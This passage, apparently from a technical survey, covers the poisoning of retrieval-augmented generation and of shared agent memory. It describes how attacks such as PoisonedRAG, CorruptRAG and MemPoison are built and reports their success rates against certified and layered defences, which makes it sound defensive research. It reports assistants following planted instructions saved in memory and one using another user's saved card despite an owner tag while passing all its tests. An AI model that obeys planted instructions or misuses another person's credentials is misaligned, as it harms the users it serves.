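All this assumes that earlier answers don't influence later ones. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) assumes that each client asks one question and that the model keeps nothing from previous exchanges. Ordinary conversations don't meet this condition, because the assistant's earlier replies are part of the input for later ones. If every reply has ε = 0.1 and the twentieth depends on the previous 19, the total ε for the twentieth is 2. One poisoned passage can then multiply the risk in that reply by up to 7.4 instead of 1.1. Shared memory can extend this dependence to other people's conversations.

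*Private-RAG* suggests reusing old answers as documents, so that the system can still retrieve something when the originals have used up their privacy budgets. This adds nothing to the total privacy loss, because the old answers are already private outputs. But it removes the benefit of analyzing poisoning one answer at a time, because a false answer caused by a poisoned passage could be retrieved again long after that passage had dropped out.

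The budgets can both hinder and help an attacker. If each document can serve only one question, a poisoned passage can directly influence only one answer. But a hostile user could ask about refunds repeatedly until the unpoisoned passages had used up their budgets, and then add new poisoned ones.

### Poisoned conversations that return as training data

Poisoned text in the document store can still affect the model's weights. If one false passage about refunds shapes the assistant's answers to 500 users, and the company later trains on those conversations, the falsehood enters the training data through all of those users' records, even though none of them did anything wrong.

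A per-user guarantee doesn't meaningfully limit the passage's effect, because the passage has changed 500 users' data. The theorem still holds at ε = 1 per user, but with k = 500 it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to e^500. Quotas and sharding by user also fail, as they do against an attacker with many accounts.

This is an inference from how the products work, not an experimental result, though each step is realistic. Intercom already trains on conversations, and 500 records are more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. They designed their records to do so, however, and conversations that merely repeat a false passage may teach the model less. Some users will also notice the mistake and correct it or vote the answer down.

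The format of the record probably matters too. If it includes the retrieved passage, training may mainly teach the model to answer from passages, which it already does. If the company keeps only the question and answer, training teaches the model to give the false deadline from memory.

An operator can limit how many training conversations any one document shapes. With a limit of five and ε = 0.1 per user, one poisoned document can multiply the risk by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A customer with ten documents could still reach 50 conversations, so the limit should apply to all of one party's documents combined. To enforce it, the operator needs a log of which passages the assistant read for each answer and who supplied them.

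Private retrieval would provide a separate bound, but that bound again depends on the accumulated ε, because the later model learns from all 500 answers. If each answer has ε = 0.01 with respect to the document, the total is 5 and the factor is at most 148. At ε = 10 per answer, the total is 5,000 and the bound is useless. The bound also requires the passage to reach the training data only through the private answers, so it wouldn't apply to records that include the retrieved articles, as Intercom's do.

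## Limiting the influence of poisoned documents in retrieval

Differentially private retrieval adds noise to limit each passage's influence, but at the ε values researchers have tested, it guarantees little once two passages are poisoned. Voting can give a firmer limit, as it does for training data. The assistant answers the question separately from each retrieved passage and counts the answers as votes, so a few poisoned passages can change only a few votes.

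### How a poisoned passage works

To mislead another user, a poisoned passage must be retrieved for that user's question and then sway the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) built passages with one part for each step. The first part makes the passage match the question, in the simplest version by repeating it word for word. The second is a short, fluent text that supports a false answer. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel et al., 2026) reports that five such passages per question were enough to mislead undefended systems more than 90% of the time. The attacker only had to know the question and be able to write to the document store. A customer of a shared assistant can write to the store and can easily guess common questions, such as those about refunds.

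The attack still works on newer systems. Mohanty and colleagues reused the original poisoned passages, placing five per question in the store and retrieving five passages for each answer. Without a defence, the system gave the attacker's answer to 79% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the figure was 89%.

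In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on three open models with seven or eight billion weights, allowing only one poisoned passage among the ten retrieved. They used Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a set of web-search questions. The undefended models gave the false answer in 24% to 65% of cases. A single passage can be more effective if it discredits the others. In the CorruptRAG attack, described in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the passage calls the correct answer outdated and offers a false "latest" one. Mohanty and colleagues list the attack's published success rates as 86% to 98%.

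Simple filters do poorly because poisoned passages read like ordinary text. In the *PoisonedRAG* tests, as Mohanty and colleagues summarise them, a filter for unnatural wording did worse than chance. Removing duplicates made no difference, because a language model had written each passage separately. Retrieving 50 passages to dilute the poisoned ones still left the attack with a 41% success rate.

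### One answer from each passage

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which keeps the passages apart. It works in three steps:

1. The search returns a fixed number of passages, usually ten.
2. The model answers the question once from each passage without seeing the others. It can reply "I don't know".
3. A program combines the answers under a rule that limits what any one of them can change.

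Suppose someone asks for the refund deadline. The model answers "30 days" from eight passages, answers "60 days" from one, and abstains on the tenth. The lead is seven votes, so the 2k+1 rule certifies the answer against three poisoned passages. If an attacker replaces three of the eight with passages that lead to "60 days", "30 days" still wins by 5 to 4. If the attacker replaces a fourth, "60 days" wins by 5 to 4.

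As with training data, the certificate still holds if up to three of the ten passages are already poisoned.

An attacker who can only add passages is sometimes weaker, because each new passage pushes out the lowest-ranked original. If the two passages that didn't support 30 days were ranked last, the vote after four additions would still be six to four for 30 days. But the operator can rely on this calculation only if it knows the original passages are clean.

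### Combining answers in free text

For free-text answers, RobustRAG uses a keyword method much like the one for private in-context learning, but without the noise. It counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and asks the model to answer using the remaining keywords but none of the passages.

In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in a fifth of the answers, excluding abstentions, or in three answers, whichever was fewer. With ten answers, the minimum is two, so one poisoned passage can't introduce a new keyword. If only five passages produce an answer, the minimum falls to one, and one poisoned passage is enough to introduce a new keyword.

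To certify an answer, the program separates the keywords that the attacker could add or leave out from those the attacker cannot affect. It generates an answer for every combination of the uncertain keywords and scores the worst answer. If more than 15 keywords are uncertain, it certifies nothing.

The other method works one token at a time. For each possible next token, the program adds up the probabilities the model gives it when shown each passage separately. Every probability is between 0 and 1, so k poisoned passages can add at most k to a token's total. If the leading token is ahead by more than k on the clean passages alone, it stays ahead. For long answers, the program can also require a minimum lead and, when the lead is smaller, use the token the model would write without any passages.

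The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-weight model, with ten passages retrieved. The ranges cover results from both methods of combining free text.

| Questions | Correct with no attack | Certified correct with one poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| Recent news, short answers | 62–71% | 37–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61–62% | 26–29% |

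Real attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow. They succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG, although some succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence. Certified accuracy fell as the number of poisoned passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned. Xiang and colleagues certified the quality of longer biographies too, but some of those scores are estimates from a sample of the possible answers rather than proofs.

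The certified percentages were measured on test questions with clean passages and known answers, and the operator has neither in live use. It can still count the leading answer's margin in a plain vote, but it can't use the published keyword procedure to determine whether a particular customer's answer is protected.

### Comparing passages by their embeddings

RobustRAG runs the model once per passage. Xiang and colleagues found that this made answers only 1.16 to 3.65 times slower, because each run reads a single passage. Quan and colleagues measured a larger slowdown, from 0.5 seconds per question without a defence to about 2.4 to 3.6 seconds. Two methods published in 2026 avoid the repeated runs by comparing embeddings or other internal representations of the passages.

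PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by joining the embeddings of its passages. For each group, it finds the distance needed to include more than half of all the groups, then picks the group with the smallest such distance. The model receives an average of that group's three embeddings, weighted by how well each passage matches the question.

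The proof requires more than half of the groups to be free of poison. One poisoned passage leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is enough, but two leave only 20. With 12 passages there are 220 groups, and two poisoned passages leave 120 clean ones, so the method can tolerate two.

On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG with the model Vicuna-7B was 68% accurate and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Without a defence, accuracy was 35% and the model gave the attacker's answer 33% of the time. But 20% of eight passages is 1.6, so the proof may not cover every question in this test.

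The proof also limits only the angle by which poisoning can turn the combined embedding, and doesn't directly limit changes to the answer. In this test the average limit was 1.91 radians, or about 109 degrees. Embeddings at a right angle have zero similarity, so the limit allows a complete change of meaning. The proof therefore doesn't explain the 1% attack success rate, which is an experimental result.

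Even a tight limit on the angle might not guard against a changed number. Mohanty and colleagues cite research on another system, RAGShield, that found that changing one number in a document, such as a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500, hardly moves the document's embedding. Changing a refund deadline from 30 to 60 days is the same kind of edit. Separate answers would show the disagreement immediately.

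RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, uses a second model, an encoder, to filter retrieved passages. It runs the encoder on the question alone, then on the question with each passage, and records how each passage shifts the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the centre of the remaining shifts with the geometric median, which a minority of outliers can't move far. It then ranks the passages by their distance from this centre and from their nearest neighbours, and gives the main model at most the closest half.

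Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every poisoned passage if fewer than half are poisoned, the honest passages lie close together, and the poisoned ones lie far enough away. An operator can't check the last two conditions without knowing which passages are poisoned. The conditions also get harder to meet as the share of poisoned passages grows, because the proof must allow for a larger error in the centre. That allowance is 1.25 times the spread of the honest passages when one passage in ten is poisoned, and five times the spread when four in ten are.

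The next table compares the defences when one passage in ten is poisoned with the *PoisonedRAG* attack. Each cell gives two ranges across the three models, the first for correct answers and the second for the attacker's answer.

| Dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53–56%, 38–40% | 58–69%, 6–18% | 63–68%, 3–6% |
| HotpotQA | 35–43%, 51–61% | 54–64%, 23–34% | 60–64%, 6–11% |
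| MS-MARCO | 52–60%, 32–34% | 72–87%, 3–13% | 71–77%, 5–9% |

RAGSentinel usually let fewer attacks through and took only about one second per question. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, it cut accuracy on HotpotQA from 76% to 61% even without an attack. With Mistral-7B, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one when about four in ten passages were poisoned.

Attackers who knew how RAGSentinel worked did only slightly better than those who didn't, but they had no access to the encoder. Quan and colleagues leave the stronger attack, in which the attacker has that access, as an open problem. This attack is realistic because operators are likely to pick a public encoder that an attacker could guess.

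### Keeping poison out of the search results

RAGPart, from *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), tries to stop poisoned documents during the search. It cuts each document into fragments, computes an embedding for each fragment, and averages the embeddings of every combination of a fixed number of fragments. With five fragments taken three at a time, each document has ten averaged embeddings, and the system runs ten searches. It returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

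If an attacker adds text to one fragment to make the search return the document, the averaging dilutes that text's effect. RAGMask hides short stretches of a document one at a time and removes any stretch whose absence sharply lowers the match with the question. Both methods reduced attack success in tests on Natural Questions and a set of financial questions, using four search models. In these tests, an attack counted as successful whenever the search returned a poisoned document, whether or not the document would have changed the answer.

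According to the RAGPart paper, the voting proof that inspired the method tolerates poisoning in fewer than half of the fragments, but only if the search returns a single document. Returning only one document can make retrieval much less useful.

The tested attacks were designed to make irrelevant documents appear relevant. A hostile customer's article that discusses refunds throughout is already relevant, so RAGPart probably won't reject it.

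### When one contributor fills the retrieved places

The limits so far count passages or fragments, but one customer can write many passages. Suppose the hostile customer adds ten articles that all give the refund deadline as 60 days, and seven of them are among the ten retrieved. The false answer wins the vote 7 to 3. The certificate is still valid because it doesn't cover seven poisoned passages, but it doesn't protect the user from the false answer. The four-vote lead even certifies that answer against one further change.

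The operator can prevent this by retrieving at most one passage from each contributor. The search ranks passages as usual, keeps each contributor's best match, and fills the ten places with the highest-ranked of these. Whatever one contributor adds, edits or deletes can then change at most one of the ten places. The vote of eight to one, with one abstention, now keeps the same winner even if three contributors are hostile, however many passages they write. This follows from the counting argument, not from an experiment.

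The limit has to apply before the search produces a shortlist. If the search first selects 50 candidates and the hostile customer's passages fill all 50 places, no other contributor's passage can be chosen. The system must also score each passage separately, because a ranking model that reads the candidates together could let a poisoned passage lower the scores of honest contributors' passages.

Keeping only one passage per contributor may discard useful context. RobustRAG can also answer from small groups of passages, so an operator could group up to three passages from each contributor together. Ten groups would still give ten votes, and a hostile contributor would control only one of them.

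As with training records, a person can get around the limit by using extra accounts, and a page that several people can edit should count toward each person's limit. Otherwise, one person could alter seven of the ten retrieved pages, even though each has a different original author. Enforcing this may require leaving out pages that share an editor.

The assistant should answer questions about the operator's own policies from the official help centre article, without taking a vote. If the help centre were treated as an ordinary contributor, it would have one vote, and nine customers could outvote it on the company's refund policy.

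### Questions that need several passages or have only one

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG relies on each useful passage being enough to answer the question alone. Suppose one passage says that business accounts follow the rules for annual plans, and another says that annual plans can be refunded within 14 days. Neither passage alone gives the refund deadline for business accounts, so a model that reads them separately can only abstain or guess.

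The HotpotQA results support this objection. Even without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 71–76% to 55–57% across the three models. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need more than one passage, they suggest splitting the question into parts and applying RobustRAG to each. In the refund example, the final answer would be certified against k poisoned passages only if the answers to both parts were.

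Larger groups also help the model combine facts, but they leave fewer votes. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, groups of three passages removed a seven-point loss of accuracy. But ten passages make only four such groups, so even a unanimous vote withstands just one poisoned group. RAGSentinel filters the passages and lets the main model read the rest together, but it keeps at most five out of ten and may drop one that the answer needs.

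Some questions have only one relevant document. If one passage gives the refund deadline and the model abstains on the other nine, that answer leads by one vote. A single false passage would produce a tie, so the certificate allows no poisoned passages. Xiang and colleagues don't try to certify answers when poisoned passages could equal or outnumber the useful ones. They argue that even a person couldn't tell which passage to believe from the text alone. The operator can overcome this limit only with information from outside the passages, such as a verified record of who wrote them.

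### Layers of defence that fail together

Mohanty and colleagues used TriShieldRAG, which has three layers, to test whether several imperfect defences can cover each other's gaps. The first layer screens each document for suspicious features, such as a copy of the question. The second ranks the retrieved passages by source, agreement with one another and relevance. In the third, three models from different companies read the remaining passages and vote on the answer.

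TriShieldRAG's three layers together reduced the success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The attacker then made two small changes, leaving out the copied question and giving each document an ordinary title. All 500 poisoned documents passed the first layer. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with TriShieldRAG and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of the time with TriShieldRAG and 86% without it.

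The first layer depended on a single rule, which gave any document containing a copied question a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking it. Once the attacker avoided triggering that rule, the later layers worked from the same poisoned set of passages. The next table shows the results when Mohanty and colleagues set how many of the five passages were poisoned. Agreement is the average share of the three models that backed the most popular answer.

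| Poisoned passages out of five | Attacker's answer | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all the passages were poisoned. Although they came from different companies, they read the same text and so made the same mistake. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separating the passages, as RobustRAG does, provides independence that mixing models does not.

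The third layer could also do harm when there was no attack. If the models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted passages and searched again. On clean data, this removed a legitimate passage for 11 of the 100 questions, often because the models had worded the same fact differently.

The second layer, which checks for agreement among passages, began to favour poisoned passages when they made up about 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had expected it to favour honest passages as long as fewer than half were poisoned. The layer measured agreement by shared words, and passages written to support one false claim can resemble each other more than honest passages by different authors do. PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel measure agreement in other ways, so these percentages don't apply to them, but an honest majority may not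 be enough for them either.

### Tracing a bad answer to a passage

When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the operator can find the passage responsible much more easily than a poisoned training record. If the operator has logged what the model read, there may be only ten passages to check, compared with 100,000 training records. The operator can repeat the question, leaving out one passage at a time, but if two passages make the same false claim, removing only one may not change the answer. RobustRAG avoids this problem because it generates a separate answer from each passage, so the operator can see which passages led to the false answer.

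RAGForensics, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches the store for the documents behind a suspected attack. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the method works over several rounds, retrieving texts and having a language model judge them with step-by-step prompts. Tan and colleagues tested it as a defence by using it to remove passages before the assistant answered. Across two models and three datasets, the attacker's answer appeared 3% to 10% of the time, so the method probably recognised most of the poison. These figures don't measure how often it wrongly flagged a clean document.

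Quan and colleagues cite several further studies from 2025 and 2026 that trace successful attacks to their causes. They treat this work as a complement to defences that act before the model answers, because tracing starts only after someone has noticed a successful attack.

Finding the passage behind a wrong answer doesn't prove that its author meant harm, because an honest article that has gone out of date can produce the same error as a poisoned one. The listed author may not have written the harmful text either. Mohanty and colleagues cite research showing that malicious content can enter through the software that converts files to text. The operator should therefore keep the original file and its edit history, and check the contributor's other passages before closing their account.

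Deleting a poisoned passage stops the search from returning it, but many systems save answers to reuse when someone asks a similar question. Mohanty and colleagues note that a saved poisoned answer remains after its source document is deleted. The operator therefore has to record which passages each saved answer used and delete the affected answers too.

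## Shared memory and conversation state

Because an assistant rewords what it reads before saving it to shared memory, a note that misleads someone may no longer match anything a user typed. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide a note's life into six phases. In a support assistant, they might go as follows:

1. Write: after a conversation, the assistant saves a note such as "annual plans can be refunded within 30 days".
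2. Store: the software indexes the note, shortens it, merges it with similar notes and eventually discards it.
3. Retrieve: when someone asks about refunds, a search places the note in the context.
4. Execute: the model answers the question, or takes an action such as issuing a refund.
5. Share: the software copies the note from one person's or team's memory into a common one.
6. Forget: the operator deletes the note or restores an earlier version of the memory.

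A user's words enter the memory when the assistant writes a note. They reach another user when a merge puts them into that user's notes, when a search returns them for that user's question, or when the software copies them into a common store. Some assistants instead keep one long conversation that everyone can add to. The model reads the whole history each time, so every message reaches the next person without a search.

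### Contamination without an attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when every user is honest. In its example, one user tells the assistant that "last year" means the past 12 months, which suits that user's purpose, and the assistant saves the exchange. Another user later asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year. The assistant applies the first user's definition and answers 2 instead of 0.

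The researchers tested two kinds of shared state, both with GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and it saves past questions with the code that solved them. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace where the model reads everyone's earlier messages. The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for one user, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, and paired each with up to three later tasks for other users. They used only tasks that the assistant got right without the convention in its memory. The contamination rate is the share of later runs whose output changed because of the earlier exchange.

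| Shared state | Contamination rate | Rate when the system cleans exchanges before saving |
|---|---|---|
| Saved solutions, MIMIC-III hospital records | 60% | 41% |
| Saved solutions, eICU hospital records | 71% | 33% |
| Shared conversation, Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that a model will often apply one person's convention to someone else's question. An operator can't use them to estimate how often colleagues mislead each other by accident, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks on related subjects.

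To clean an exchange, a language model rewrites it, keeping the facts and removing personal preferences and local definitions. If the model can't separate the two, the system saves nothing. Cleaning worked well for conversation. In EHRAgent, it removed the sentence that asked for rounded costs but left the rounding in the saved code, which the assistant then copied. Conventions about the overall method were the hardest to remove because no single line of code contained them. On MIMIC-III, cleaning reduced contamination from these conventions only from 44% to 41%.

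Users may not notice these failures, since 98% of those on eICU were confident wrong answers and only 2% were missing answers. A filter for malicious text is also of little use, because the first user's request was reasonable.

### Deliberate poisoning

Wang and colleagues designed their attack, MemPoison, to survive the selection and rewording an assistant does before it saves a note. In a shared workplace assistant, the attacker plants the note by taking part in the conversation, and the note has no effect until a question contains the trigger. In the setting that most favoured the attacker, the attack succeeded 95% of the time, and it still worked against paraphrasing and filters for unnatural wording.

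When each user has a separate memory, an attacker can't add to a victim's notes by talking to the assistant. Wang and colleagues describe how the attacker can instead put the text in a web page, shared document or email that the victim's own assistant reads and may save. The attacker then has to reach each victim separately, and each poisoned note misleads only the person whose memory contains it.

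Saved procedures seem especially risky. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared text planted in the current conversation, memory and reusable skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall. It also found that assistants that resisted an attack within one interaction could still fail to resist a delayed one.

The effect of a planted note also depends on the memory system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one malicious instruction to the output of a tool, such as an email the assistant had opened, and then gave the assistant more tasks. Each task began with a fresh context, so the instruction could affect later tasks only through memory. They used four main measures:

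- The insertion success rate is the share of runs in which the memory contained the poison after the first task, whether whole, reworded or in part.
- The retrieval success rate is the share of later tasks for which the memory returned some of the poison.
- Task-level behavioural reach is the share of later tasks in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted.
- Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which that happened at least once.

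The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of tasks. The first figure in each cell is for the original poison, and the second is for a version that another model had improved through trial runs against that memory system.

| Memory system | Inserted | Retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
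| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored the poison, so most of the difference arose after storage. Graphiti often stored the full text, but its search returned extracted facts that could leave out the instruction. With Letta, the original poison affected a small share of runs and almost as large a share of tasks, which suggests that once it affected one task, it affected most of the tasks that followed. This may be because Letta keeps some core notes in the context permanently.

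When the assistant acted on a poisoned note, it could save a record of its actions that also contained the poisoned instruction. With A-MEM, 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the original poisoned note also retrieved at least one such copy. With the improved version, 63% did. An operator who deleted only the original note would leave the copies in memory.

A memory full of harmless notes weakened the attack. When the researchers first loaded about 50 old conversations and mixed tasks from four subject areas, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. Even so, 45% of Memora runs included at least one affected task. Large amounts of clean training data offer much less protection, probably because only a limited number of notes fit in the context, whereas training records have no such limit.

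These tests used a single agent's memory, so they don't measure harm between users. In a shared memory, the later tasks would come from other people.

### Separate stores and ownership checks

An operator can apply provenance to the context by recording who owns each note and using that record to decide who receives it. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosure between synthetic users to a pooled memory that returned other people's notes. Any one of three controls could block this disclosure:

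- With separate stores, the search covers only the notes of the person asking.
- With an owner filter, everyone's notes share one store, but the search considers only those whose label matches the person asking.
- With a check on the results, the search covers everything, and a program removes other people's notes before the model reads them.

MemLeak measured disclosure, not poisoning, but its result for private notes should also apply to poisoning, because a note that never enters another user's context can't change that user's answer. As with separate adapters, the protection doesn't depend on k, the number of poisoned notes.

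This protection doesn't cover notes meant for everyone, since every reader is allowed to receive them. It also fails when the victim's own assistant saves poisoned content from an email, because the note then belongs to the victim and passes all three controls.

If the program checks who owns the notes only after the search, a hostile user can still keep the victim's notes from reaching the model. For example, if the search returns five notes and all five belong to the hostile user, the program removes them all and the model receives none of the victim's. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar loss without an attacker. Keeping only the retrieved notes that a language model attributed to the person asking left the assistant with no notes in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. Separate stores avoid this problem, as does filtering notes by owner before the search ranks them.

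Software can also record ownership correctly but fail to enforce it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a memory shared by several agents. The system kept a complete history for all 50 chains of notes and identified every writer correctly. However, its semantic search returned notes in 43.9% of the 164 cases where it should have refused, and missed 14.3% of the 28 notes it should have returned. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) found that deletion and access controls didn't always work consistently for different users of a shared memory.

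### What owner labels change

An operator can also write the owner's name in the note, where the model will read it. In AppWorld, a simulation of apps and their users, So and colleagues tested this with passwords. They measured whether another person's password entered the context, whether the assistant used it, and whether that person's account changed.

A pooled store of 763 past logins from 99 users exposed someone else's password for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. The assistants rarely used these passwords. With notes retrieved in the usual way, DeepSeek Flash used another user's password in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three runs when the notes presented the passwords as facts about the current user.

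Misuse became common when the memory's only password for an app belonged to someone else but was presented as the user's. In this stress test, each of the seven models used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and made changes to it in 4 to 15. Misuse fell from 92 runs to 1 when the notes named their owners, across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in that respect.

The next table shows, for two of the models, in how many of 35 runs the model misused the account. Some rows differ in sentence format as well as in the owner label.

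| How the notes identified the owner | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | 31 | 31 |
| No owner, but the instructions said to use only the requester's passwords | 13 | 25 |
| Owner tag after the password | 23 | 28 |
| Owner tag, plus a warning that some earlier sessions were for other users | 1 | 16 |
| Owner field before the password | 4 | 3 |
| Owner named in a sentence about the earlier session | 0 | 1 |
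| Requester wrongly named as owner in that sentence | 13 | 19 |
| Requester wrongly named in the field before the password | 32 | 30 |

A tag after the password had little effect on these two models. In one run, DeepSeek bought earbuds with the other person's saved card despite the tag. The run passed all nine of the task's official tests, so a developer who measured only task success would have missed the harm.

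The last two rows matter most for poisoning. Anyone who can choose the owner's name can make the label misleading, so the software should take the name from the login, not the conversation. Correct labels also modestly reduced task success when the memory contained only the user's own passwords. Naming the owner in a sentence led to three to five fewer successful tasks per model.

Text labels do less against planted instructions. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that each served one user and loaded saved files in later sessions. Without a defence, planted instructions showed no steady decline over five rounds of later use. In tests on three models, marking the files as untrusted made the assistants less likely to save a planted instruction, but rarely stopped them from following one they had already saved. When told that they could edit the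 files and challenge suspicious entries, the assistants never removed or changed one.

The contrast may arise because the model needs an owner's name to know which account a password opens, whereas an "untrusted" marker requires it to disregard an instruction it would otherwise follow. Neither label guarantees anything, because the operator still relies on the model to respond correctly.

### How summaries lose their sources

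A correct source label can also be lost when the software combines notes. Suppose the help centre gives a refund deadline of 30 days, while two customers claim in separate conversations that support staff allowed them 60. The assistant might summarise this as "Customers can request a refund within 30 days, or 60 on request." If the database stores only one author per note, it may list the assistant or nobody. The summary also omits that the 60-day claim came only from customers, so it looks more trustworthy than either customer's message.

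According to So and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues showed that combining memories can erase the authority of the original source, and Kwon showed that it can make hearsay look like confident fact. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the assistants in another. The saved notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the assistants rely on the claim less.

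Merging conversations can also increase one contributor's influence. Suppose the memory turns 1,000 conversations into 50 notes, each summarising 20 of them. A hostile customer who took part in ten conversations supplied 1% of the total, but could have influenced ten notes, or 20%, if each conversation went into a different note. If the assistant then answered from each of those ten notes separately and took a vote, the customer might control every vote, even though each note also drew on 19 honest conversations. A note therefore counts as data from every party that contributed to it, as does a training record that several parties shaped.

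Cleaning up after poisoning requires the same record. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Shang and colleagues in which an assistant kept learning new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Limiting the authority of derived notes

A simple rule prevents a summary from gaining trust it hasn't earned. Give each source s a level of authority a(s), with a higher number for a more trusted source. A note that draws on sources s₁ to sₙ must then satisfy

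a(note) ≤ min(a(s₁), …, a(sₙ))

If the help centre has authority 2 and a customer has authority 1, the refund summary can have authority of at most 1. A similar rule protects privacy by restricting access to the summary to people who could read all the sources.

Lin and colleagues describe TMA-NM, a system by Louck that ties a note's authority to authenticated origins and explicit endorsements. Louck studied three ways a claim can seem to gain authority: a summary can drop the claim's source, a trusted tool can repeat the claim, and several notes can appear to confirm one another when they don't. For example, an assistant might copy a customer's claim to the company wiki, then read it back as if the company had written it. Louck checked this rule for assigning authority with a limited formal model and a separate mathematical argument, but the result depends on the software labelling every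 origin correctly.

MemLineage, by Ouyang and Hou, uses signed records of how each note was derived to decide whether the assistant may take a sensitive action. Its guarantee holds only if the system scores every important link between a note and its source above a set threshold. If the link to a hostile source scores too low, the system might not apply that source's low authority to the derived note.

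The minimum rule becomes restrictive when each summary combines many conversations. If 5% of conversations are untrusted and each summary combines 20 at random, about 64% of summaries will contain at least one untrusted conversation and receive the lowest level. With four conversations per summary, the share is about 19%. An operator can avoid much of this restriction by summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

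Deletion has a similar drawback when the system must also remove everything derived from a source. Lin and colleagues report tests of LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues that does this. Forgetting 1% of the turns in ten long conversations erased 73.0% of the derived notes when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when the assistant worked from four turns at a time. The score for answering questions from the remaining notes fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn windows.

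### Information-flow control

Information-flow control uses these labels to decide what the assistant may do. Each item in the context has a label, and anything the system derives from it inherits that label. Before the assistant uses a tool, a program outside the model compares the labels on the request with a policy. For example, the policy might allow a refund only when the customer requests one in their own message. If the request came from a shared note, the program blocks it or requires confirmation.

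A language model can mix everything it reads, so once the context includes one untrusted note, a cautious system has to treat all the model's later output as untrusted. Lin and colleagues list three systems, CaMeL, FIDES and PCAS, that separate control of the task from the data it uses. Such a system can work out the steps from the user's request, then treat shared notes only as data for those steps. For example, a note can supply a date but can't add a step that sends money.

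If the labels and the policy are correct and every tool call goes through the check, poisoned notes can't trigger a forbidden action. This holds however many notes the attacker writes and however convincing they are, whereas differential privacy and voting protect only against a limited number of poisoned units. This protection also doesn't depend on the model following a warning.

The guarantee covers which actions are possible, not whether an answer is correct. An assistant could read a false note and tell a customer that the refund deadline is 60 days without using any tool that the policy restricts. An allowed action can also go wrong if a customer asks for help with a payment and a poisoned note supplies the account number. Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues that addresses this second problem by asking the user to confirm the exact value for a particular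 tool. Its formal proof covers actions in a single-user version. Extending the proof to community endorsements requires additional assumptions about probability.

An operator could also stop untrusted notes from influencing answers, but would lose any correct information in them. Lin and colleagues cite work by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements passed a content filter. In the cases studied, giving less weight to notes from untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but could also exclude correct information.

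The labels also cover only the context. A backdoor in the weights could make the model misuse a tool in response to an ordinary customer request, and if every item in the context is trusted, the check may allow the action. Text from an untrusted note can also end up in the weights if the company later trains on conversations the note influenced, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't preserve its label.
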